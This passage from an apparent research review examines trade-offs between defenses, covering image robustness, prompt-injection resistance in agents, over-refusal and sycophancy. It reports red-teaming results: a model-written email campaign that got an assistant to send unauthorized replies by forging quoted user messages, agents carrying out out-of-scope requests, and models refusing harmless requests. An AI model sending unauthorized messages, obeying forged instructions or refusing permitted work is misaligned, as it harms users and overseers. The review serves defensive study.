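Rowe and colleagues also found a clear case of negative transfer. They trained CIFAR10 networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its loss combines the ordinary error on unaltered pictures with a penalty for changing the answer when an attacker alters the picture. A setting $\beta$ controls the weight of the penalty.

| Training | No attack | l-infinity | Rotation and translation |
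|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 0.0 | 25.9 |
| TRADES against l-infinity, $\beta = 3$ | 86.4 | 51.2 | 15.5 |
| TRADES against l-infinity, $\beta = 6$ | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 |

The two networks trained against noise were less accurate on rotated pictures than the undefended network. They were also less accurate on unaltered pictures, which could explain part of the gap. It does not explain all of it, because the undefended network kept 28% of its ordinary accuracy under rotation, while the two defended networks kept 18% and 22% of theirs.

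Tramèr and Boneh had found a small change in the opposite direction for the same pair of attacks, from 5.9% to 9.0%. Their undefended network was much weaker against rotation than the other team's, and the two teams also trained their networks and searched for harmful rotations differently. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* had already reported that l-infinity training sometimes reduces robustness to rotation. So the harm occurs in some set-ups but not others.

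In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for harm across a wider range of attacks. They tested 32 attacks of five types, at different strengths, on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. One type, elastic distortion, shifts neighboring pixels together as if the picture were printed on rubber. Training on strong elastic distortions generally made networks more accurate on such distortions and less accurate under every other type of attack. Kang and colleagues present this as an effect of training on larger distortions, so they may be comparing these networks with ones trained on milder distortions. If so, the result shows that strengthening a defense can reduce accuracy under other attacks, but not that the defended networks were less accurate than undefended ones.

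Kang and colleagues could see this effect only because they varied the strength of the attacks. If an attack defeats every network or none of them, it can't show whether training made a network more vulnerable. They recommend starting at a strength where training on the attack barely reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The strongest version, they say, should either greatly reduce accuracy even after training or alter the pictures enough to confuse people. They also found that l2 training was a better general defense than the more common l-infinity training. It was slightly worse against l-infinity attacks but better against all the others.

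Wang, Wei and colleagues made the broadest comparison when they trained their l-infinity network further. Their study covers 21 attacks, and for 11 of them they published a matrix showing how further training on each one changed accuracy under all 11. The next table gives the average change across the 11 attacks, in percentage points, calculated from the matrix.

| Further training on | Average change |
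|---|---|
| Gabor noise (striped patterns) | +6.5 |
| l1 | +5.3 |
| l-infinity | +2.8 |
| l2 | +1.8 |
| Elastic distortion | −0.3 |
| Blur | −0.5 |
| Fog | −2.0 |
| Snow | −3.4 |
| Pixel | −4.6 |
| JPEG (changes to the compressed image) | −9.0 |
| Wood-grain patterns | −10.8 |

Training on any of the three lp attacks helped on average, while training on seven of the eight other attacks did harm. The exception, Gabor noise, improved resistance to all three lp attacks. Within the lp family, further l-infinity training raised accuracy under l2 attack by 7.7 points, but l2 training lowered accuracy under l-infinity attack by 10.5 points. Testing only one direction would therefore give a misleading picture of how compatible the two defenses are.

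These losses are measured against a network that already had some protection, so much of the harm may come from undoing earlier training. Training on the pixel attack even reduced resistance to that same attack, which a conflict between attacks cannot explain. Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that each training period, at three passes through the data, may have been too short for the networks to settle.

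They also offer a mathematical account of how training on one attack can undo protection against another. Suppose that further training moves the network's parameters by a distance $D$. The average loss under the two attacks then changes by at most about

$$-gD\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda D^2.$$

Here $g$ is the steepness of the average loss, $\psi$ is the angle between the direction that best reduces the average loss and the direction that best reduces the loss under the new attack, and $\lambda$ is the greatest curvature of the average loss. The first term is the benefit of moving in a partly helpful direction, and the second is the risk of overshooting. The average loss is sure to fall only if

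$$D < \frac{2g\cos\psi}{\lambda}, \qquad \psi < 90^\circ.$$

Widening the angle from 60 to 76 degrees roughly halves this safe distance. The formula is an approximation for small movements, but it explains why training on a single attack for a long time is risky.

The harm in the matrix comes largely from training on one attack at a time. Wang, Wei and colleagues started from the same network and trained on all 21 attacks, picking one at random at each step. Average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 53.8% under the three lp attacks and from 35.9% to 49.0% under the 18 others. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 82.9% to 84.6%. Their own method, which favors attacks whose training has recently helped against the others, did slightly better than random selection on the 18 and slightly worse on the lp attacks. Some conflict remains, because resistance to lp attacks declined slightly as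 they added more of the other kinds.

### How far better training has narrowed the gap

Several later methods try to reduce the drawbacks of joint robustness. MSD chooses between attacks during the search itself, by generating a candidate change of each type and keeping the most harmful. E-AT trains only on l1 and l-infinity attacks, the two extremes of the lp family, and relies on this to cover l2 as well. RAMP encourages a network to respond similarly to different lp attacks on the same picture. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty on correlations among a network's internal weights and compared the result with earlier methods on CIFAR10, using l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks at two sets of limits. The smaller limits allow l-infinity changes of 2 steps out of 255, and the larger ones allow 8 steps and three times as much l2 change. The l1 limit is the same in both.

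| Method | Small limits: no attack | Small limits: union | Larger limits: no attack | Larger limits: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 training | 85.6 | 56.4 | 74.6 | 35.6 |
| E-AT | 87.2 | 55.4 | 83.5 | 25.5 |
| RAMP | 86.3 | 59.1 | 74.4 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with S2O | 87.1 | 59.9 | 74.9 | 37.5 |

The 2026 method's union accuracy was 3.5 points higher than the 2019 method's at the small limits and 1.9 points higher at the larger ones. At the larger limits, E-AT kept much higher ordinary accuracy but withstood l2 attacks on only 25.5% of pictures, so its shortcut failed at those limits. None of these figures can be compared directly with the 61.1% from 2019, which was measured against two attacks instead of three, with an l1 limit about a third lower.

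At the small limits, each method's union accuracy equaled its accuracy under the l1 attack alone. Every image classified correctly under the l1 attack was also classified correctly under the other two, so union accuracy can improve only if resistance to l1 improves. A low union accuracy may therefore mean only that one attack is very hard to resist, and a comparison with specialist models is needed to determine how much is due to conflict.

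Rowe and colleagues trained separate specialists for l-infinity noise and rotation. On MNIST, their networks trained on the worse of the two attacks fell 1.5 to 3.3 points short of the highest possible union accuracy, depending on $\beta$, while Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 network fell 7.6 points short. On CIFAR10, the shortfall was 3.2 to 4.7 points, compared with 5.3 for Tramèr and Boneh's network. The comparison is rough because the attacks weren't identical, but it suggests that better training removed most of the shortfall on MNIST and less of it on CIFAR10.

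In one recent comparison, training against a second attack did not reduce robustness to l-infinity noise. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained one copy of a network against l-infinity attacks and another against l2 attacks, and repeatedly averaged their weights into a single network. On CIFAR10, the averaged network withstood l-infinity attacks on 46.2% of pictures, compared with 44.4% for a network of the same size trained only against l-infinity. An older joint method, which averages the losses under the two attacks, reached 39.5%. Averaging weights may well improve networks trained against one attack too, so a fair comparison would also use it for them. The label "union" in *Generalist++* is misleading because it refers to the mean of the two accuracies. The averaged network scores 55.7% on that measure, but its true union accuracy, the share of pictures on which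 it withstands both attacks, can't exceed 46.2%.

Another approach keeps the specialists separate inside one network. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) started with an l1 specialist and an l-infinity specialist and found a path between their weights along which networks still perform well. They used parts of several networks from this path as experts, and added a small component called a router that picks an expert for each picture. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 categories, union accuracy across l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, which has larger pictures in 100 categories, it was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD.

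But an attacker can target the router. Zhang and Wang tested l-infinity noise designed both to send a picture to the l1 expert and to fool that expert. As with gradient masking, allowing more specialized experts on ImageNet-100 improved the standard test score but weakened the defense. Accuracy under standard l-infinity attacks rose from 42.0% to 47.5%, while accuracy under the targeted attack fell from 38.2% to 15.7%.

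Even with the more cautious choice of experts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.6% under the targeted attack. If that attack had the same noise limit as the standard one, the network's true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, so it no longer beats the 15.2% reported for MSD.

### Memorization and privacy

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR10 networks against both attacks. The networks got every training picture right but withstood both attacks on only about 60% of test pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorized more of the training data because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. Memorization is also a privacy problem, since a model that treats its training examples differently from new ones may reveal whether a particular person's record was among them.

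In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey how defenses against one risk to security, privacy or fairness affect the others. They conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie many of these interactions. For example, adversarial training can make a network more robust to altered images but also make it easier to work out which examples the network was trained on. Measuring robust accuracy would not detect this leak.

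## From image perturbations to agent dispositions

Agents don't sort pictures into categories, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them directly. But its proof needs only two situations that look identical and require opposite answers, and agents can meet those too. An "access denied" message may be a glitch that a persistent agent should work around, or a restriction it should respect. A notice in a file may be a genuine rule or a forgery. The argument that such cases force a trade-off has three premises:

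1. Two threats can present the agent with the same evidence while calling for opposite responses.
2. The agent has no further evidence or action that would tell them apart.
3. Both threats occur where the agent works.

If all three hold, the agent pays for any gain against one threat with a loss against the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved a version of this for a request that is appropriate in one state of the world and an attack in another, when everything the agent can observe is the same in both. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent carries out the request. It can't depend on which state is real, so

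$$\Pr(\text{carries out the attack}) + \Pr(\text{blocks the genuine request}) = p + (1 - p) = 1.$$

An agent that blocks 90% of these attacks therefore also blocks 90% of the matching genuine requests. If the request is for a travel refund, the agent is only less useful. But when dismissing genuine text is itself dangerous, as with a real legal obstacle to changing a contract, the agent is exposed to a second threat.

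### Whether two threats can look the same

One objection is that real cases are rarely identical. Yang and colleagues found that photographs of different objects differ by far more than the noise an attacker is usually allowed to add. Genuine and planted messages might be just as well separated.

But the gap between photographs protects a classifier only because the attacker is limited to small changes. Someone writing an email to an agent has no such limit and can copy the wording and layout of a genuine message exactly. The forged and genuine messages then differ only in things the attacker can't reproduce, such as a cryptographic signature or an entry in a protected database.

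Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how convincing such emails can become to an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had not authorized the assistant to send anything. A second copy of the model wrote the emails and revised them after each failure. The original emails made the assistant send a reply in 0.67% of cases, and the revised ones succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. In one scenario, the assistant called the original email a prompt injection but mistook the forged quotation in the revised version for the user's own words.

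This is strong evidence that the model couldn't tell the two apart, but weaker evidence that nobody could, because the forged quotation arrived in an email from someone else and a search of the user's sent messages would not have found it.

### Checking, asking and stopping

The second premise is the weakest of the three. An image classifier has to answer from the picture it receives, but an agent can look up a sender, compare a claim with company records, ask its user or stop. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that their theorem no longer applies to a pair of cases if a trusted verifier correctly tells the agent whether an action is appropriate. They reply that each verification method covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims.

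Partial verification makes the trade-off milder. Let $P_G$ and $P_A$ be the distributions of everything the agent observes, including the results of its checks, in genuine cases and in attacks. A standard result in statistics is that for every policy,

$$\Pr(\text{acts} \mid \text{attack}) + \Pr(\text{blocks} \mid \text{genuine}) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_G, P_A).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If attacks and genuine requests produce identical evidence, the two error rates add up to at least 1. If a check correctly identifies 90% of each but cannot distinguish the rest, the sum can be as low as 0.1. The agent could then carry out 5% of attacks and block 5% of genuine requests.

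Pant and Lohani (2026) use the same distance in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* to show that a model can't identify trusted text without error if its internal representations overlap with those of untrusted text. The harness, however, can record which tool returned each piece of text and keep that record outside the model. That record would reveal that a system message was forged, but not that a real colleague was lying.

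Sometimes the missing evidence is context. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user let an agent handle a certain type of request from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests when it had seen no earlier requests, and 7.0% after a history of legitimate ones. The rate fell from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. All three models still carried out more than 90% of the requests they were supposed to handle.

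Asking the user also brings in new evidence, but an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue as a problem with systems that rely on human confirmation. A person who has to approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading them.

Stopping gives an agent no new evidence. It is a good response if an unnecessary stop does little harm, but a forged compliance warning succeeds by making the agent stop. Classifiers gain surprisingly little from a similar option, which is to reject a suspicious picture instead of labeling it. Suppose a classifier labels the original picture correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version up to a distance $\epsilon$. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Tramèr proved that such a classifier can be turned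 into one that never rejects a picture and withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$.

The new classifier receives a picture altered by at most $\epsilon/2$. If the old one rejects it, the new one searches within $\epsilon/2$ for a picture that the old one accepts, and copies that label. The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within range. The label is also correct, because every picture in the search lies within $\epsilon$ of the original. The search may be far too slow to use, but it shows that being able to reject pictures at most doubles the attack size a classifier can withstand. When Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detection defenses, the reported results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, which makes those results doubtful. The trade-off between robustness to different attacks also applies to classifiers that can reject. The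 proof relies on distances between pictures, so it doesn't cover agents, but it is a reason to doubt that letting an agent stop can replace verification.

### Whether both threats occur

Planted instructions can appear almost anywhere an agent reads, but genuine rules appear in fewer places. An agent that compares shoe prices on public websites has no reason to obey any page, so it loses nothing by ignoring every instruction it finds there. The third premise is false for that agent, but it holds for an office agent whose finance procedures are in a shared folder that outsiders can also write to.

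A company can sometimes make the premise false by moving its rules to a place that only authorized staff can edit. It should be more careful about relying on an attack being rare today. Attackers choose methods that work, so forged warnings may become common once many agents obey warnings without checking them.

### Threshold and discrimination

The evidence for genuine inputs usually overlaps partly with the evidence for bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, describes this situation with two quantities. The threshold is how much evidence an agent requires before it accepts an input as genuine. Discrimination is how well the agent's evidence separates genuine inputs from bad ones.

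Suppose an agent gives each input a score for how genuine it looks. Scores for bad inputs follow the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ and scores for genuine ones follow $\mathcal{N}(d, 1)$, so $d$ measures discrimination. The agent accepts every input that scores above a threshold $t$. It needs $t = 1.645$ to accept only 5% of bad inputs, and it then rejects a share $\Phi(1.645 - d)$ of genuine ones, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives the percentage of genuine inputs rejected.

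| Bad inputs accepted | $d = 1$ | $d = 2$ | $d = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 12 | 2 |
| 5% | 74 | 36 | 9 |
| 1% | 91 | 63 | 25 |

Moving down a column makes the agent more skeptical, so it rejects more genuine inputs as well as more bad ones. How many genuine inputs it rejects depends on $d$. An agent that accepts only 5% of bad inputs rejects about three quarters of genuine ones at $d = 1$, but only 9% at $d = 3$. Moving right, to a higher $d$, reduces one error without increasing the other.

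Evaluators can estimate both quantities from test results. If $H$ is the share of genuine inputs that an agent accepts, $F$ is the share of bad ones and $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, then

$$d = z(H) - z(F), \qquad t = -z(F).$$

By this formula, Claude Sonnet 4.6's discrimination in the experiment with the colleague's requests was about 2 without a history and about 3 with one. With emails that falsely claimed permission, SecAlign's training raised the rate of unauthorized replies from 54.0% to 88.2%, and that of authorized ones from 97.7% to 99.8%. Discrimination fell from about 1.9 to 1.7, a small difference given how rough such estimates are near 100%. The threshold moved much more, by about 1.1 towards sending.

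Negative transfer can occur even when discrimination improves. In the invented office example from the beginning, the undefended agent followed 60% of planted instructions and 60% of genuine rules, so its discrimination was zero. Prompt B cut these figures to 10% and 35%, which raised discrimination to about 0.9. But it also raised the threshold so far that the agent broke more genuine rules than before.

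Real prompts seem to act mostly on the threshold for refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on the same harmful and harmless requests under eight types of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. At the study's average discrimination, about 2.4, this shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from roughly 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions, including a default for uncertain cases, also made models readier to refuse, but discrimination barely changed, from 2.36 with vague prompts to 2.41 with the most detailed.

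The study covers refusals in chat, not actions by agents, and it tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each. But if the pattern holds for agents, a prompt that asks for more skepticism or persistence will usually reduce one kind of error and increase another.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied models' decisions about whether to act. On an existing test of tool use, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but made opposite mistakes. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Pushing both models to use the tool more often would therefore improve Gemma's decisions but worsen Phi's.

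The researchers then wrote 1,880 questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one, and tested 44 open models. They could move the threshold by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activity, or by training the model to imitate a copy altered in this way. Neither method changed discrimination significantly. Training on correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold.

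### Excessive invariance

A model may also discriminate worse than its evidence allows because training taught it to ignore something important. Adversarial training rewards a classifier for keeping its answer when a picture changes slightly. This discourages the classifier from changing its answer when it shouldn't, but can lead to the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which it keeps its answer even when the change makes that answer wrong.

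Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this with a network that preserves all the information in a picture until its final step. They combined the information that determines the category of one picture with all the other information from a second. The resulting picture looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. A standard network had a similar weakness. Neither result depended on a defense against small changes.

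Tramèr and colleagues, whose altered digits defeated a model with a mathematical guarantee, also tested whether such defenses make the problem worse. For each of 100 handwritten digits, a program found the most similar example of a different digit and made the original look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand.

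The researchers compared the models' labels with these human labels, using only automatically altered pictures that people now read as a different digit. When changes were limited to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the pictures, while a network trained against noise of that size agreed on none. When the limit was 0.4, the undefended network agreed on 51% and a defense called Binary-ABS on 8%. The number of pictures was small, but other results also point to negative transfer. Across a series of networks, those trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often.

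The cause is that the distance used to define the defense doesn't always match how much a change alters the picture's meaning. A few strokes can turn a three into an eight, while a larger change to the background may leave it a three. If a defense covers only changes smaller than those strokes, the background change may still fool the model, but if it covers larger ones, the model learns to ignore the strokes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches human judgment is as hard as solving the classification task.

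Ordinary tests can miss the damage. The standard digits are centered and cleaned up, so crude features predict their labels well, and the test set may contain none of the ambiguous shapes that would reveal the problem.

Something similar can happen when training teaches a model to ignore instructions in documents. Whether text is an instruction in a document is only a rough guide to whether it should affect what the agent does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested models on 4,300 injections written by people, with the user asking for email summaries and warnings about suspicious content. Neither the original Llama model nor SecAlign, which was trained to ignore such injections, sent an unauthorized email. But the original flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

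### Three causes of conflict

Conflicts between defenses can come from indistinguishable inputs, a coarse learned rule or shared internal machinery, and each calls for a different remedy.

If the inputs are truly indistinguishable, a larger model or more training can't help. The agent needs new evidence, such as a signature, a protected record or an answer from its user. Without it, developers can only choose a threshold that reflects how common and harmful each error is.

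A coarse learned rule is easier to fix because the input already contains the evidence. In *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), a language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One attack replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and another replaced a single word with its opposite, which should usually change it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

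| Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Against synonym attacks | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| On both kinds of change | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Training the model against synonym attacks made it more vulnerable to antonym attacks. Training it against both made it more robust to both than ordinary training did, so the two kinds of input must have been distinguishable. However, the jointly trained model resisted synonym attacks less well than the model trained only against them.

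The same remedy worked less well for handwritten digits. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) found that training on noise cut the network's agreement with people on altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both noise and altered digits raised agreement to 71.0%, but accuracy under noise was 79.0%, compared with 88.9% for the network trained on noise alone.

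Coarse rules also explain some refusals of harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how safety training can teach a model to react to words that harmful and harmless requests share. Adding harmless training examples that closely matched these triggers reduced unnecessary refusals. With less closely matched examples, the model refused more harmless requests but also resisted more attacks. Sometimes the right examples may be too numerous to collect. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a task in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but a robust one, though it exists, takes an exponential amount of data to learn.

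When two behaviors share internal machinery, training that changes one also changes the other, even on inputs that have nothing in common. Dong and colleagues found a possible sign of this. Models that approved more harmful actions also tended to approve more unnecessary ones on other questions, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across 27 models. But a model's threshold on these questions didn't consistently predict its threshold on other tests, so any shared threshold applies to only some decisions. If two behaviors share machinery, developers could move one to a separate model or to the harness, or train both together and measure both.

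Developers can begin a diagnosis by giving the conflicting cases to a careful person who has the same information and tools as the agent. If that person can't tell them apart either, the agent probably needs better evidence. If the person can, developers should try training the agent on contrasting examples of both kinds. Shared machinery becomes the more likely explanation if that training fails, or if a defense changes the agent's behavior on tasks that look nothing like the attack.

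## Skepticism toward users

Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a failure called sycophancy. Developers can train a model to stand by its answers, but users are often right, and a model that has learned to resist false claims may also ignore true ones.

### Training a model only to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small language models argue about trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several replies, some stubborn and some accommodating, and the conversation branched from each one. A reply earned a point if it contained the right answer, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. Comparing the scores of the replies at a given turn showed whether it was better to hold firm or give way.

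The researchers used these comparisons to train three versions of each model. One learned only to resist wrong answers, one learned only to accept right answers, and one learned from a balanced mixture of both. The table shows the percentage of test conversations in which each version ended with the right answer.

| Model | Training | Starts right, hears a wrong answer | Starts wrong, hears the right answer |
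|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| | Accept only | 20.9 | 62.6 |
| | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| | Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| | Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| | Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

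Training models only to resist wrong answers cut their acceptance of right answers by 40 to 48 points, a clear case of negative transfer. Balanced training, which taught them both to resist wrong answers and to accept right ones, undid nearly all of this damage. The models had therefore learned a coarse rule, roughly "disagree", and contrasting examples taught them a better one. Only Mistral resisted wrong answers less well after balanced training than after resist-only training.

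The largest model became slightly worse even at resisting, because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer at all. A common test of sycophancy, which measures how far accuracy falls after a user replies "I don't think so. Are you sure?", would not have revealed this. The original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only version's fell by 0.4 points, but it had started at 43.9%.

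The researchers could also predict in about 96% of cases whether the balanced 8B model would change its answer, using the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. How confident the two sides sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities works well for trivia, where the model usually assigns the right answer a higher probability, but it offers little protection against a plausible falsehood.

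Other training methods also differ in how well they preserve a model's willingness to accept correct corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. The user then gave the right answer but added "I am not sure". Models trained to imitate examples of non-sycophantic behavior accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with a reinforcement-learning method, which rewards good results, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

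But these users gave no evidence. A hesitant suggestion looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell which it is. This is a case of indistinguishable inputs, and rejecting the suggestion isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Unsupported yielding and warranted updating

A fairer test gives the model a reason to change its mind. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish two kinds of changed answer. Unsupported yielding means giving up a correct answer because someone objects, without new evidence. Warranted updating, which they call rational updating, means correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. If $y^*$ is the right answer, $\hat y_0$ the model's first answer and $\hat y_1$ its second, the two rates are

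$$\text{yielding} = \Pr[\hat y_1 \ne y^* \mid \hat y_0 = y^*,\ \text{objection}],$$
$$\text{updating} = \Pr[\hat y_1 = y^* \mid \hat y_0 \ne y^*,\ \text{evidence}].$$

The test has two turns. In the first, the model answers a question on its own. In the second, the user either proposes a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or supplies a reference note, such as a Wikipedia passage. In another version, the user presents the note's content as a personal belief.

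Ma and colleagues tested four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B from Meta, Gemma 3 4B from Google, and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba. The questions came from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure facts), EX-FEVER (claims to label true or false) and AQuA (math problems). Before extra training, the two Llama models yielded on more than 70% of the answers they had right, Gemma on 49.9% and Qwen3 on 17.1%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading a neutral, unattributed note, but only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same content as a belief, so they already gave less weight to users' claims than to the note.

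The researchers then trained each model to keep correct answers under pressure, to update on evidence, or both. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 in percentage points. A good defense makes a model yield less to pressure without making it update less on evidence.

| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating on a neutral note | Updating on a user's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Against pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
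| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The worst damage was on EX-FEVER, where training against pressure cut yielding by 32.9 points but also cut updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Before training, the model corrected about 80% of its wrong answers on such questions after reading a neutral note, so training removed roughly two thirds of that ability. On PopQA, the same kind of training improved every measure.

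Across all models and question sets, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, it also reduced at least one kind of updating. Training for updating alone often increased both. On AQuA, for example, it raised Llama 3.1's updating on neutral notes by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

Ma and colleagues still count a trade-off in seven of 16 cases after joint training, but that count somewhat overstates the problem. Gemma's only trade-off was a fall of half a point in one kind of updating. Three of the others involve Qwen3, for which even training purely against pressure increased yielding on all four question sets, so those cases are little evidence of whether the two goals conflict. The remaining three cases are more serious. For Llama 3.2, joint training lowered updating on neutral notes by 24.3 points on EX-FEVER.

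The mix of training examples may also matter. Llama 3.1's joint training set contained 875 examples of updating but only 336 of resisting pressure, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deliberately balanced their training set. Where joint training worked, as on EX-FEVER with Llama 3.1, the model must have been able to tell pressure from evidence. In that case, as in the 2024 experiments, resisting pressure conflicted with updating on evidence because the model had learned a rule too coarse to separate the two.

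### Shared neurons and steering directions

Ma and colleagues favor a different explanation, that yielding and updating share internal components. They looked at neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the text, and attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. For each component, they estimated how much an objection or a note changed its activity, and how much that change shifted the model between the right answer and a wrong one. They ranked the components by their influence on each behavior.

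On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons and 26 to 35 of the 50 most influential attention heads were the same for both behaviors, depending on the model. Each model has at least 229,000 neurons, so two random selections of 50 would almost never share even one.

The researchers also measured the average direction in which objections and evidence each moved a model's internal activity. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged between 0.40 and 0.84, depending on the model and question set, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Steering a model by adding a fixed direction to its activity would therefore tend to change yielding and updating together.

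To separate them, Ma and colleagues removed from each direction the part that it shares with the other. If $v_y$ is the yielding direction and $v_u$ the updating direction, the corrected yielding direction is

$$v_y^{\perp} = v_y - \frac{v_y \cdot v_u}{\lVert v_u \rVert^2}\, v_u.$$

They tried 36 combinations of model, type of component and goal, and counted a combination as selective if it improved both kinds of updating without increasing yielding. Separating the directions increased the number of selective combinations from five to ten. This modest gain is smaller than it sounds because the test had only 120 questions. For Llama 3.1, a rise of 1.5 points in updating means one more corrected answer, and several combinations qualified by margins that small. Gemma's best result came from steering with the original directions.

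The overlap may also explain less than it seems to, because both measurements compare a model that has received a second message with one that hasn't. Anything the model does on receiving any message will appear in both. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.785 between the directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones. When Lee shuffled the labels at random, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.9, so Lee withdrew the result.

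The overlap also doesn't predict where joint training fails. Gemma had the largest overlap among the top 50 neurons on every question set, yet joint training worked best on it. Joint training worked worst on Qwen3, which had the smallest overlap on three of the four sets.

### Updating on claims from any source

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide better evidence for a shared mechanism in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that much of what looks like an attempt to please the user is a general tendency to believe what the prompt contains. They gave four leading models multiple-choice questions with an added claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when it came from the user. When the user and a source such as a professor backed different wrong answers, the models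 tended to side with the source. The user's claim also had about the same effect when only a private grader would see the answer.

If this is right, models that resist users should also resist other sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how often a model adopted a claim from the user and, in separate prompts, from a source described as trustworthy. Half of the claims corrected a wrong answer the model had given.

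| Model | Adopts the user's claim | Adopts the credible source's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

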